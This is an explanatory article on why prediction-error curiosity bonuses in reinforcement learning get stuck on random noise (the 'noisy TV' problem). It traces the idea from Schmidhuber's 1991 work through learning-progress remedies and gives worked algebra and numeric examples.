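# Why prediction-error curiosity rewards get stuck on random noise

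## Prediction-error bonuses and the two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction-error bonus is a reward that a reinforcement-learning agent gives itself when its model of the world predicts the next observation wrongly, and it grows with the size of the error. Researchers add these bonuses to make agents explore. A wrong prediction usually marks a place or event the agent does not yet know, so rewarding such errors should draw it towards what it has still to learn. The method fails where outcomes are random. No amount of experience makes a fair coin predictable, so the agent keeps making errors and receiving the bonus, and it may stay with the randomness instead of exploring. This failure is usually called the noisy TV problem, after the standard example of a television showing static.

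### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, to act through trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation from its environment, such as a game screen or a robot's sensor readings, and chooses an action. It then receives the next observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. Rewards are the agent's only feedback on which actions were right, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

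Since an action can pay off much later, the agent's objective is a sum over future steps, and the sum usually gives less weight to distant rewards. The result is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In a worked example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. An agent that collects the same reward R at every step forever has a return of R/(1 − γ), a case covered in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). With γ at 0.99, that return is 100 times R, so a small steady reward can add up to a large return.

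Many tasks have sparse rewards, meaning that almost every step gives no reward. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) give the examples of a maze that rewards the agent only at the exit and a robot arm that must finish a long sequence of movements before it receives any reward. An untrained agent acts mostly at random, and if it never reaches the exit, every attempt scores zero and the agent can't learn which actions are better. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms, became the standard test of this difficulty. DQN, an early deep-learning agent that played many other Atari games well, scored 0% of the human average on it, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*. Simple remedies, such as occasionally choosing a random action, do not help much. Achiam and Sastry (2017) explain in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for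 Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agents encounter rewards too rarely to learn to seek them.

An exploration bonus fills the gap with a second reward, which the agent computes for itself:

r = rᵉ + βrⁱ

The extrinsic reward rᵉ comes from the task, the intrinsic reward rⁱ is the bonus, and the weight β sets how much the bonus contributes to the total reward. The oldest kind of bonus is based on visit counts. If the agent has been in a state N times, it receives 1/√N for going there again, so the bonus is large for new states and small for familiar ones. This works in a small grid, where the agent returns to exactly the same square, but it does not work directly on camera images or game screens. These hardly ever repeat pixel for pixel, so nearly every state would count as new. Prediction error avoids this problem because a model that has learned from similar images can predict an image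 it has never seen.

### The forward model and its bonus

The agent's forward model is a learned function, now nearly always a neural network, that predicts the next observation from the current observation and the chosen action. The agent uses the difference between the predicted and actual observations both as the signal for correcting the model and as the bonus.

Predicting every pixel of an image is hard and mostly beside the point. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, therefore let the model predict a shorter list of numbers, the features φ(x), which a second network computes from the observation x. Their bonus is the squared error of that prediction:

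rⁱ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The bonus is the sum of the squared differences between the forward model's guess f and the features of what came next. This form is still in use. For example, *CIG-RL* (2026) uses it to reward an agent that has to estimate the source of a release from scattered measurements, on the expectation that the error will gradually fall as the agent learns.

The other usual form is surprisal, which suits a model that outputs probabilities instead of a single guess:

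rⁱ = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

The vertical bar means "given". The lower the probability the model gave to what happened, the larger the surprisal. With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. An outcome the model considered certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, one it gave a probability of one half has 1 bit, and one it gave a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Burda and colleagues treat squared error as a special case of surprisal in which the model's probabilities follow a bell curve of fixed width. For most of what follows, it makes no difference which of the two formulas an agent uses.

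Either bonus should fade as the forward model learns. Suppose the agent enters a room for the first time. The model predicts badly, the bonus is high, and training makes the policy more likely to return. Each visit supplies data about the room, so the predictions improve and the bonus shrinks until it is no higher than in the rest of the familiar building. By then, some other unexplored place offers a larger bonus. Designers want this behaviour. Achiam and Sastry write that intrinsic rewards should ideally vanish as the learned model approaches the true one, because by then the agent has seen enough and should be learning from the task. A bonus that persists changes the problem the agent is solving. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this can pull the trained policy away from the best solution to the original task.

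### Errors that learning removes, and errors that it does not

All of this assumes that a prediction fails because the model has not learned enough yet. In the unexplored room, nothing moves. Another room in the same building contains a screen of static, on which each pixel turns black or white at random at every step. On a first visit, the forward model predicts both badly. After many visits, it can predict the unexplored room almost perfectly. It can also learn a fair amount about the screen, including where the frame is, how bright the picture is on average, and that the pixels do not depend on one another. But it cannot learn which pixels will be white at the next step, because nothing in the present observation determines that.

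The uncertainty about the room is epistemic: it comes from a lack of data or learning and shrinks with experience. The uncertainty about the next frame of static is aleatoric: it remains however much data the model sees, because the outcome itself is random given the model's inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, have a neat pair of their own. A coin will land heads or tails, and even the best model of the toss can only give probabilities. The Swahili word "kichwa" means either "head" or "tail", and a reader who knows no Swahili may be exactly as unsure about that as about the coin. But a dictionary settles the second question and nothing settles the first. The numbers alone, fifty-fifty in both cases, do not reveal which kind of uncertainty they express. (The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest, since what can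 be reduced depends on what one counts as knowledge, a point that *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) connects with old disputes about probability.)

Entropy, variance and the noise floor describe randomness that a model cannot remove by learning. The entropy of an outcome is the average surprisal of a model that knows the true probabilities. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) also defines it as the average amount of information needed to determine the outcome. The variance of an outcome is its average squared distance from its mean. The noise floor is the expected prediction error that remains at a given state and action after learning has converged.

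Suppose a screen shows 100 by 100 pixels of random noise, with each pixel equally likely to be 0 (black) or 1 (white) at every step. A forward model trained on squared error minimizes its expected error by predicting 0.5 for every pixel, a uniform grey. Its squared error is then 0.25 per pixel, or 2,500 for the whole screen, at every step. Under surprisal, the error is 1 bit per pixel, or 10,000 bits for the screen. These are the noise floors, and a larger network or more training would not lower them. The motionless room has a noise floor of zero, provided that the model can also predict the agent's own movements.

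### A reward for the wrong quantity

Designers intend the bonus to reward epistemic uncertainty, but it measures the total error, whatever the cause. That total falls towards zero in the room but stops falling at the noise floor in front of the static, so after enough training the static earns a larger bonus than anything the agent has already learned. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) explain that the agent ought to seek the errors it could still learn to remove, but it observes only the sum of those and the rest. They trace the first diagnosis to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1991. Surprisal has the same problem as squared error. According to *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), a policy that seeks surprisal will learn to sit in front of a noisy TV even when the picture contains no new information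 about the environment. OpenAI compares such an agent to a gambler at a slot machine. The noise is passive if the screen is already on when the agent arrives, and action-triggered if the agent holds the remote control and produces new random pictures by changing the channel.

Suppose the static gives a bonus of 1 at every step, while the new room gives 10 at the first step, with each later bonus 10% smaller than the last. The room gives the larger bonus until the twenty-third step, when its bonus falls below 1. With γ at 0.99, the discounted total over an unlimited future is 100 for staying with the static and about 92 for staying in the room. The agent would still leave the static for another unexplored room next door. But if the next room is at the end of a long corridor that the forward model already predicts perfectly, the agent gets no bonus during the walk, and beyond some distance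 it does better to stay with the static. A real agent must also guess that the far room offers a bonus, because it has never collected one there.

The agent's policy maximises the discounted sum of its bonuses, and with these numbers that sum is largest at the static. The fault lies in the reward, not in the agent or its training. *Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example, in which a designer rewards a football-playing agent for touching the ball and it learns to tap the ball over and over instead of trying to win. Better optimisation does not fix this kind of fault, and an agent that learns faster may reach the television sooner.

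Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, make the point precise by setting aside learning difficulties and asking only which policies score highest under a given reward. They imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts up, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display dark. Play keeps the display running, with digits and colours that vary according to a probabilistic rule the agent already knows, so the agent learns nothing from watching it. Although inspection would reveal the one fact worth finding out, the policies that maximise discounted surprisal are exactly those that skip it, at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

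A crude fix is to shrink the bonus on a fixed schedule. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) divides the prediction error by a constant times the number of steps so far. This makes the bonus for watching static fade, but the bonus for rooms the agent has not found yet fades at the same rate, so static keeps its advantage as long as any bonus remains.

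Achiam and Sastry concede that their surprisal bonus does not vanish and that, once the model is correct, it steers the agent towards the noisiest transitions. But they argue that the bonus provides most of its benefit long before then. If the agent finds the task's own reward while the forward model is still poor, it may never reach the noise-seeking stage. This argument depends on the randomness being small compared with what the agent still has to learn, and their derivation of the bonus does assume a small entropy and a model that is still far from the truth. That may well hold in a nearly deterministic game, but a screen that yields 10,000 random bits at every step is far too random, and the bonus can favour the noise from the first visit.

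## How the problem was first recognised, 1990 to 2010

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then at the Technical University of Munich, proposed the prediction-error bonus and also raised the main objection to it. He dates his proposal that an agent should reward itself for wrong predictions to 1990. By April 1991 he had concluded that the idea would fail in random environments, so he based the reward on the fall in error over time instead, which researchers now call learning progress. His reasoning was sound, but the accompanying experiment did not test the central claim.

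### Rewarding wrong predictions

Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), the conference version of the proposal, describes an agent made up of a model network that predicts the next input and a controller that chooses the actions. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) summarises how the two interact. The controller receives a reward whenever the model's predictions don't match reality. As the model improves, the reward shrinks, and the controller gets "bored" (Schmidhuber's word) and turns to parts of the environment that the model still predicts badly.

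In the original implementation, the model had an extra output unit that learned to predict the model's own error. The controller's goal was to activate this unit, so it favoured actions after which the predicted error was high. The predicted error served as another reward alongside those from the task, so the agent needed no separate mechanism for curiosity.

Rewarding prediction error works as intended only if the model improves wherever it currently predicts badly. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), Schmidhuber writes that he had assumed this "implicitly and optimistically".

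### The objection of 1991

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* drops the assumption that the environment is deterministic. Schmidhuber argues that in a non-deterministic environment, the controller will focus on whatever is inherently unpredictable, because it keeps receiving rewards there even though there is no reason to expect the model to improve.

Schmidhuber adds a related problem that doesn't involve randomness, which is that some parts of an environment follow rules that are harder to learn than others. For example, a room might have a door that opens when the agent pushes it and a row of lamps that follow a long, complicated code. A beginner can learn the door in a few tries and will make almost no progress on the lamps, but the lamps produce more errors, so an error bonus sends the agent to them first. Schmidhuber wanted a system that would start with the easy tasks. His 2005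 account also mentions the predictor's computational limits, since a model too weak to represent the code will keep making errors on the lamps forever. Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, states the general point that even in a deterministic environment, a high error does not imply that the predictor is about to improve.

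According to Schmidhuber's 1991 paper, an agent can waste training time by continuing to explore either what its model already predicts well or places where the model is unlikely to improve. An error bonus prevents only the first. To prevent the second, the agent needs to estimate how much further learning would achieve. In Schmidhuber's view, randomness and difficulty both make this estimate necessary.

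### Rewarding the fall in error

Schmidhuber's remedy starts with a second learned module, the confidence module C, which receives the same input as the forward model and learns how wrong the forward model's prediction is likely to be. In the simplest of his several versions, C counts how often the model has failed in exactly the same situation, so 10 failures in 20 attempts give an estimate of one half. In another, C is a neural network that learns the expected squared error. For his experiment, he used a network that predicted the absolute difference between the model's output and the correct value.

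On its own, C only measures the noise along with everything else. If its output were the reward, the agent would go straight to the static, as the 1990 agent would. Schmidhuber instead rewards the change in C's output:

rⁱ = C(before) − C(after)

Both terms are C's estimate of the error for the same observation and action. The agent computes the first before C learns from the latest result and the second afterwards. The reward is positive if the expected error falls and negative if it rises.

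Suppose each result moves C's estimate a tenth of the way towards the actual error. In a room that the model is starting to predict better, C predicts an error of 10 and the actual error is 8. C's estimate drops to 9.8, and the agent receives the drop of 0.2 as its reward. In front of the screen of 100 by 100 random pixels, the squared error is 2,500 every time. Once C's estimate reaches 2,500, it stops changing and the reward is zero. Other kinds of noise produce errors that vary. If the error is 0 or 4 with equal probability, C's estimate settles near 2, and the reward for each result is about 0.2 or -0.2, which averages to zero.

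This works because, if C keeps a separate estimate of the expected error for each situation, the rewards from repeated visits add up (before discounting) to C's first estimate minus its latest one. However long the agent stays, its total reward can't exceed the amount by which the expected error has fallen. But if C's first estimate is too low, a new room will at first push the estimate up, and the agent will be penalised for entering a place where it has a great deal to learn. C's estimates therefore need to start high, or at least catch up quickly.

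To turn the reward into behaviour, Schmidhuber used Q-learning, a method that estimates the discounted future reward for each action in each state. One step of his algorithm runs as follows:

1. The agent usually takes the action that its controller recommends, and otherwise a random one.
2. The forward model predicts the result. The agent acts, observes what happens, and trains both the forward model and C on the outcome.
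3. The agent adds the fall in C's output to any reward from the task.
4. It moves its value estimate for that state and action towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the next state.
5. It trains the controller to choose the action with the highest estimate.

Because each estimate includes the value of the next state, the agent can learn to cross a well-known corridor to reach a room where its model will improve. But these estimates go out of date, since the agent may have nothing left to learn in a room that gave a high reward last time. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, says this was not a problem in his small test world, where the agent kept revising its estimates, but he admits that the approach lacks a theoretical justification.

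The 1991 paper also contains a version without C. Here another network, H, learns to predict how the next training step will change the forward model's output, and the bonus is the absolute value of H's prediction. Each frame of static changes the output in a different direction, and over time the changes cancel out, so H learns to predict a change of about zero if it learns slowly enough. The absolute value has to be taken after this averaging. The individual changes are never zero, so an agent rewarded for the size of each one would still collect a bonus from static indefinitely.

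In the 2006 paper Schmidhuber proposes what he considers a sounder measure. The agent tests the old model and the newly trained one on everything it has observed so far, and its reward is the reduction in total error. Using the whole history matters because a model can improve on the latest observation while getting worse on all the earlier ones. On the random screen, a model that predicts each pixel by its average so far has a squared error close to 2,500 on each new frame, so an error bonus stays close to 2,500 too. But recomputing the averages after the nth frame reduces the total error over all n frames by only about 2,500/n, so by the thousandth frame the reward is down to 2.5. It never quite reaches zero, since the averages always shift a little towards the newest frame, but it soon becomes too small to outweigh the reward for anything the model can really learn.

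The drawback is that every test takes longer as the history grows. Schmidhuber wrote in 2006 that no implementation had yet used such a measure. All of them, including his own, had used simplifications and ignored the misleading effects that could arise when a model changes as it goes along.

### What the 1991 experiment tested

Schmidhuber's agent moved around a two-dimensional world with 100 states. The forward model had to predict the environment's reactions, which were partly random and partly deterministic. The forward model, C, the controller and the value estimates were all neural networks. Schmidhuber scored each agent by the sum of its model's squared errors on the deterministic reactions only, so failures to predict the random ones didn't affect the score. With the new reward, this score fell up to 10 times faster than with random search. He explains that the curious agent soon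 found the states where its model could still improve and concentrated on them, while random search wasted a lot of time in states that offered no improvement.

This is good evidence that a directed agent can learn faster than an undirected one, even in a world that contains noise. But Schmidhuber did not run the 1990 error bonus in the same world, so in 1991 he argued that the trap existed without measuring it. If he was right about the bonus's weakness, an agent using it would have spent its time in the random states and might have done worse than random search. It might also have done fairly well, if the deterministic states had produced larger errors at first and the agent had learned most of them before noise became the main source of error. (Achiam and Sastry defended their surprisal bonus with much the same argument in 2017.) We cannot tell which would have happened from a comparison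 with random search.

"Up to 10 times" is also the best case, not an average. The paper refers readers to an April 1991 technical report for details, but that report is now hard to obtain. Cybertronai's *curiosity-three-regions*, a modern reconstruction of the experiment, relies on the conference abstract and Schmidhuber's later reviews because the full report could not be found.

### A competence map without noise

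Not all researchers working on similar ideas at the time worried about randomness. In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, Sebastian Thrun of Carnegie Mellon University and Knut Möller of the University of Bonn describe a "competence map". Like C, the map is a network that learns to predict how large the forward model's error will be. Their agent uses it to seek out places where the model is inaccurate, as Schmidhuber's 1990 agent did with predicted error. They explicitly assume that the agent will learn the most there.

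The assumption did no harm in their test, in which a simulated robot had to get past an obstacle to a goal without crashing. The paper mentions no random element in the room. Without randomness, every error comes from a lack of learning, so going where the errors are is a good way to remove them. An agent that explored at random crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs and found neither of the two good paths. The agent with the competence map crashed in 4,000 of 15,000 runs and found both. Its model error fell to 0.4% of its starting value, compared with 2.5% for random exploration.

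One detail of Thrun and Moller's method might have helped the agent escape noise, though their paper does not discuss the problem. At each step, the agent also trains the map to predict the largest possible error at a few randomly chosen states and actions, five in their simulations. They did this because a model slowly loses accuracy in places the agent has not visited for a while. The training also makes those places increasingly attractive, and one could eventually become more so than a patch of noise whose errors are below the maximum. The agent would then leave the noise, though it would probably come back.

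### Measuring the change in beliefs

Schmidhuber's next version, published in 1995 with Storck and Hochreiter, used probabilities to handle random worlds. According to Schmidhuber's 2010 review, the agent's reward was proportional to the difference between its predicted probabilities before and after each observation. This is a form of information gain. After a thousand tosses of a fair coin, one more toss barely changes the estimated probability of heads, so the agent receives almost no reward, even though the toss still has a surprisal of 1 bit. The experiments again compared the method with random exploration.

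Schmidhuber also points out that a simple statistical learner would miss the pattern in the decimal digits of π. A short program can compute all of them, but this learner cannot predict the next digit from the last few any better than by guessing. It would find the digits as boring as noise, while a learner that could search for programs would have a pattern to discover. A reward for learning progress therefore depends on what the agent can learn, and it can turn the agent away from a real pattern as well as from noise.

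### Robots and situations where nothing can be learned

In the early 2000s the idea spread to developmental robotics, which tries to build robots that acquire skills gradually, as children do. Error bonuses were still in use despite the 1991 objection. Schmidhuber noted in 2005 that Singh, Barto and colleagues had recently used prediction errors directly as curiosity rewards. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, at Sony's research laboratory in Paris, took the objection seriously, partly because real robots can break. In their 2004 workshop paper, *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, they warn that a robot which seeks the most unpredictable situations might drive into walls at high speed, where it learns nothing and may damage itself.

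They also found that learning progress can fail as a reward if it is measured carelessly. The obvious method is to average the robot's recent prediction errors, 150 of them in their set-up, and to reward any drop in that average from one period to the next. But a robot can get this reward without learning anything. It bumps randomly into walls for a while, which it predicts badly, and then stops and looks at a wall, which it predicts well. Its average error falls, and this counts as progress. To get the reward again, the robot has to raise its average error by going back to bumping into walls, so the reward still draws it to unpredictable situations.

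Oudeyer and Kaplan solved this by comparing similar situations. Their robot divides its experience into regions, each with its own small predictor, and splits a region in two once that region contains more than 250 examples. It measures progress separately in each region. A wall is no easier to predict today than it was yesterday, so staring at it earns no reward. Schmidhuber's 1991 reward had already avoided this particular mistake, since it compares two estimates for the same observation and action, although Oudeyer and Kaplan describe their system as more robust than his.

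They tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy, and it could make sounds whose pitch determined what the toy did. Low sounds made the toy move at random. Middle sounds made it stop, so the distance depended on how the robot drove, which was complicated but learnable. High sounds made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. The robot started with no information about these effects.

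The robot first concentrated on the high sounds, where it made quick progress. When it had little left to learn there, it moved on to the middle sounds and practised predicting the effect of its wheel speeds. It spent as little time as possible on the low sounds, but still made them occasionally because one action in ten was random. This is a more direct test than Schmidhuber's, because the low sounds are action-triggered noise and Oudeyer and Kaplan recorded how much time the robot spent making them. The experiment shows that a robot with the remedy avoided the noise, but there was again no error-seeking robot to show how much worse it would have done without it.

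It is somewhat unclear when Kaplan and Oudeyer switched from rewarding prediction errors to rewarding improvements in prediction. Schmidhuber wrote in a 2005 paper that they had done so only recently. However, Oudeyer and Kaplan attribute the careless version of learning progress to their own 2003 system, which suggests that they were already rewarding improvement by then.

### The screen of white noise and the coloured boxes

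The familiar image of an agent in front of a screen came from Schmidhuber's later work, which tried to explain art and science as well as exploration. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, imagines an agent with a camera. Its observations are perfectly predictable if it always stays in the dark, because they never change, and completely unpredictable if it sits "in front of a screen full of white noise". He considers both situations uninteresting because in neither can the agent find a shorter description of what it has seen.

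The two examples rule out two simple rewards. An agent rewarded for correct predictions should stay in the dark, and one rewarded for prediction errors should watch the screen. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) uses the same two examples to reject the traditional information-theoretic notion of surprise as a measure of what is interesting.

In 2010 Schmidhuber added an example with red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new geometric pattern that the agent can easily learn, and each blue box contains a white-noise generator. With a reward for learning progress, the best policy is to open the next unopened red box. A reward for prediction error would favour the blue boxes, because the noise keeps producing errors however long the agent observes it.

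An agent rewarded for improving its model can sometimes predict which places will be worth exploring before it visits them. In the box example, it can learn that red boxes have been worth opening and apply this to a red box it has never seen. This only works if learnable places look different from noisy ones. If all the boxes were grey, the agent would have to open each one and watch for a while to tell whether it could learn from it.

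The name "noisy TV" is newer than the problem. The 1991 paper refers to non-deterministic environments and does not mention a television, and Oudeyer and Kaplan's unpredictable object is a toy. In 2007 Schmidhuber gave an example very close to the modern one, but he called it a screen full of white noise. OpenAI was using the name by 2018, in the article that compares the agent to a gambler, but it is unclear who used it first.

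## The calculation that shows why the bonus does not decay

Schmidhuber argued in 1991 that where outcomes are random, the errors continue although the model cannot improve. He made the argument in words, and a few lines of algebra make it exact. The average prediction error is always the sum of two terms. One depends only on the environment, and the other measures how far the model is from the truth. Training can reduce only the second. Squared error and surprisal each split in their own way, and which noise is most attractive can depend on which of them is used.

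### Splitting the squared error

Take one state and one action, and let Y be the number the forward model has to predict, such as the brightness of a pixel at the next step. Y is random and has a true mean μ. The model has to make its prediction m before it sees Y. Adding and subtracting μ gives

Y − m = (Y − μ) + (μ − m)

The first bracket is the distance of the outcome from its own mean, and the second is the distance of that mean from the prediction. Squaring both sides gives

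(Y − m)² = (Y − μ)² + 2(Y − μ)(μ − m) + (μ − m)²

Now average over all the outcomes that could occur, writing E for the average. In the middle term, μ − m is a fixed number and Y − μ averages to zero, because μ is the mean of Y. The middle term therefore disappears:

E[(Y − m)²] = Var(Y) + (μ − m)²

The variance Var(Y) does not depend on m, so changing the model does not affect it. The best possible model predicts m = μ and still has an average squared error of Var(Y), which is called the noise floor. If the model predicts many pixels or features, their variances add up.

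*Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) defines the aleatoric part more generally, as the expected error of the best possible predictor. Its agents predict a quantity that depends on their later actions as well as on the next observation, so randomness in their own choices also increases this error.

The second term, (μ − m)², can shrink to zero but may not. Mavor-Parker and colleagues divide it further by imagining the same model trained on many different histories. They call the spread of its predictions across those histories the model's variance, which is separate from the variance of the outcome. The squared distance between the average prediction and μ is the bias. More data reduces the model's variance, so they want the agent to seek out situations where that variance is high.

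*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) gives a more practical list of the causes of prediction error: too little data on similar cases, randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best model available. Only the first makes prediction error useful as an exploration bonus. In the formula, randomness is part of the variance of Y, and so is missing information, because that variance is relative to what the model can see. Too little data, limited capacity and unsuccessful training all add to (μ − m)².

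### Splitting surprisal

For surprisal, let p(y) be the true probability of outcome y and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. The expected bonus is the average of −log q(Y), where the outcomes occur with their true probabilities. Adding and subtracting log p(Y) gives

E[−log q(Y)] = E[−log p(Y)] + E[log p(Y) − log q(Y)]

The first term on the right is the entropy H(p), which again does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the truth, or the average extra surprisal that comes from using the wrong probabilities:

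E[−log q(Y)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The divergence is never negative. The natural logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1, so the average of log(q/p) is at most the average of q/p − 1. The second average is the sum of the model's probabilities over all outcomes that can occur, minus 1, which is at most zero. The divergence is the negative of the average of log(q/p), so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when the model's probabilities are correct. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the coin is fair, its expected surprisal is about 1.74 bits, made up of 1 bit of entropy and 0.74 bits of divergence that training can remove.

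A designer who knew p could reward the divergence without the entropy. Achiam and Sastry start from that reward but replace it with surprisal, because an agent in an unknown environment cannot compute the divergence. Aubret and colleagues trace the noise problem to this replacement. In a deterministic environment, the outcome that occurs has a true probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so omitting log p changes nothing. In a random environment, omitting it leaves the entropy in the bonus.

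A theorem in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* extends the split to a predictor that averages over many possible environments. The predictor's expected surprisal is the information the observation carries about which environment is real, plus the entropy the observation still has once the agent knows the environment.

### A fair coin and a transition that the model can learn

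Suppose a coin shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the forward model predicts the mean of the n flips it has seen. The variance of a flip is 0.25. The mean of n flips is on average correct, but it varies around 0.5 with a variance of 0.25/n. The expected squared error on the next flip is therefore

0.25 + 0.25/n = 0.25(1 + 1/n)

A model that uses surprisal needs a slightly different rule. Otherwise, after only heads, it would give tails a probability of zero, which makes the surprisal of tails infinite. Adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the counts can prevent this. The table gives the expected bonus under both rules.

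| Flips seen | Part from noise | Part still to learn | Expected squared error | Expected surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.08 bits |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.275 | 1.06 bits |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.2525 | 1.01 bits |

After one flip, half of the squared error is learnable and so still useful for guiding exploration, but after 100 flips, 99% of it is noise. Over 100 predictions, starting after the first flip, the noise adds 25 to the agent's total bonus and the learnable part adds 1.3.

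These figures are for a model that gives every past flip equal weight. A model that moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each new flip never settles, because it keeps following the latest results. Its expected error stays at about 0.263. The excess over 0.25 comes from the gap between the model's prediction and the true probability, but more flips do not reduce it.

Suppose the agent can also choose a learnable transition whose error is 1 on the first visit and halves with each further visit. Its bonuses are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, so their total never exceeds 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the coin's noise floor alone is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25. On the first visit, the learnable transition gives 1, and a coin that the agent has seen once gives 0.5. On the second visit, they give 0.5 and 0.375. From the third visit onwards, the coin gives more.

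An agent with 1,000 such transitions within reach could visit each one twice, taking 2,000 steps, before returning to the coin. This case favours Achiam and Sastry's argument that an agent can do its useful exploring before it gets stuck on the noise.

Distance makes leaving the coin much less worthwhile. Suppose the agent is at the coin, which it knows well, and one learnable transition lies L steps away along a path the model already predicts perfectly. The agent can walk there, collect bonuses of 1 and 0.5, and walk back. This takes 2L + 2 steps, in which it could have collected 0.25(2L + 2) by staying at the coin. Ignoring the discount, the trip is worthwhile only if L is less than 2. For a group of 100 learnable transitions next to one another, the limit rises to 200 steps, though discounting shortens it because the agent gives up the coin's bonus first and collects the new ones later.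 A single coin can therefore keep an agent away from small discoveries nearby, but not from a large unexplored area at a moderate distance.

### Which noise attracts most

The choice between squared error and surprisal as the bonus matters here, though it doesn't for much of the theory. Suppose one screen has a single random pixel that is 10 or −10 with equal probability, and another has twenty independent random pixels that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Once the model has learned all it can, the noise floors are as follows.

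| | One pixel at ±10 | Twenty pixels at ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (summed variance) | 100 | 20 |
| Surprisal (entropy) | 1 bit | 20 bits |

An agent with a squared-error bonus prefers the single pixel by five to one, while an agent with a surprisal bonus prefers the twenty pixels by twenty to one. They differ because variance depends on how far apart the possible values are, whereas entropy depends only on how many there are and how evenly the probability is spread over them.

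With a squared-error bonus, the agent seeks the transitions whose features have the highest summed variance. Burda and colleagues use this bonus in their large-scale study, but they give a common description that fits a different bonus. They write that even with a perfect model, the expected reward in a random environment is the entropy of the transition, and that the agent will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy. That is correct for a surprisal bonus whose model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the true ones.

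They do present squared error as the surprisal of a model with a bell curve of fixed width, and it may seem that the entropy claim should carry over. It does not, because a curve of fixed width cannot adapt to the noise. Suppose a feature really follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the model has learned the correct mean but must use a standard deviation of 1. Its expected surprisal is about 73 bits. Only 5.4 of them are entropy. The other 68 are divergence, and the model cannot remove them because it can't widen its curve. If the true standard deviation were 1, the model would be correct and its expected surprisal would be 2.0 bits. So a tenfold increase in the spread raises a calibrated surprisal bonus from 2.0 to 5.4 bits and the fixed-width version from 2.0 to 73. (For quantities that vary continuously, the absolute number of bits depends on the unit of measurement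 and can be negative, so only the differences mean much.)

The two rankings agree if every place has one random feature with bell-curve noise, because the place with the highest variance then also has the highest entropy. With several independent features, the rankings can differ, because squared error depends on the sum of the variances, while the entropy of bell-curve noise depends on their product. For example, variances of 9 and 1 give more squared error than variances of 4 and 4, but less entropy.

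Smaller design choices can also weaken or reverse the agent's preference. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) measures the error as a distance without squaring it, so its noise floor is the average distance from the mean rather than the variance. The single pixel then has a floor of 10 and the twenty pixels have a floor of about 4.5, so the preference falls from 5:1 to just over 2:1. In the random network distillation paper, Burda and colleagues subtract a running mean from each dimension of the observation, divide by its running standard deviation and clip the result. If a designer did the same to the pixels that a forward model has to predict, ±10 would become ±1. The single pixel would then have a variance of 1 and the twenty pixels a total variance of 20, so the squared-error agent would prefer the twenty.

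### When noise becomes a trap

A noise floor above zero traps an agent only if the floor differs between places the agent can reach. Suppose every observation contains the same amount of noise, for example because the camera is poor, and this adds a constant c to the expected bonus at every step. If the agent acts forever, the noise adds the same amount, c/(1 − γ), to every policy's return. This does not change which policy is best, so the agent still goes where it has most to learn.

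*Beyond Surprise* (2023) gives an example of the same point about comparing bonuses. One method gives a bonus of 200 at every step, and another gives 1 for novel steps and 0 for the rest. The first gives a far larger bonus for a novel step, but only the second favours novelty. In a footnote on deterministic transitions between continuous states, Achiam and Sastry use similar reasoning to drop the entropy from the objective, since they treat it as the same for every policy.

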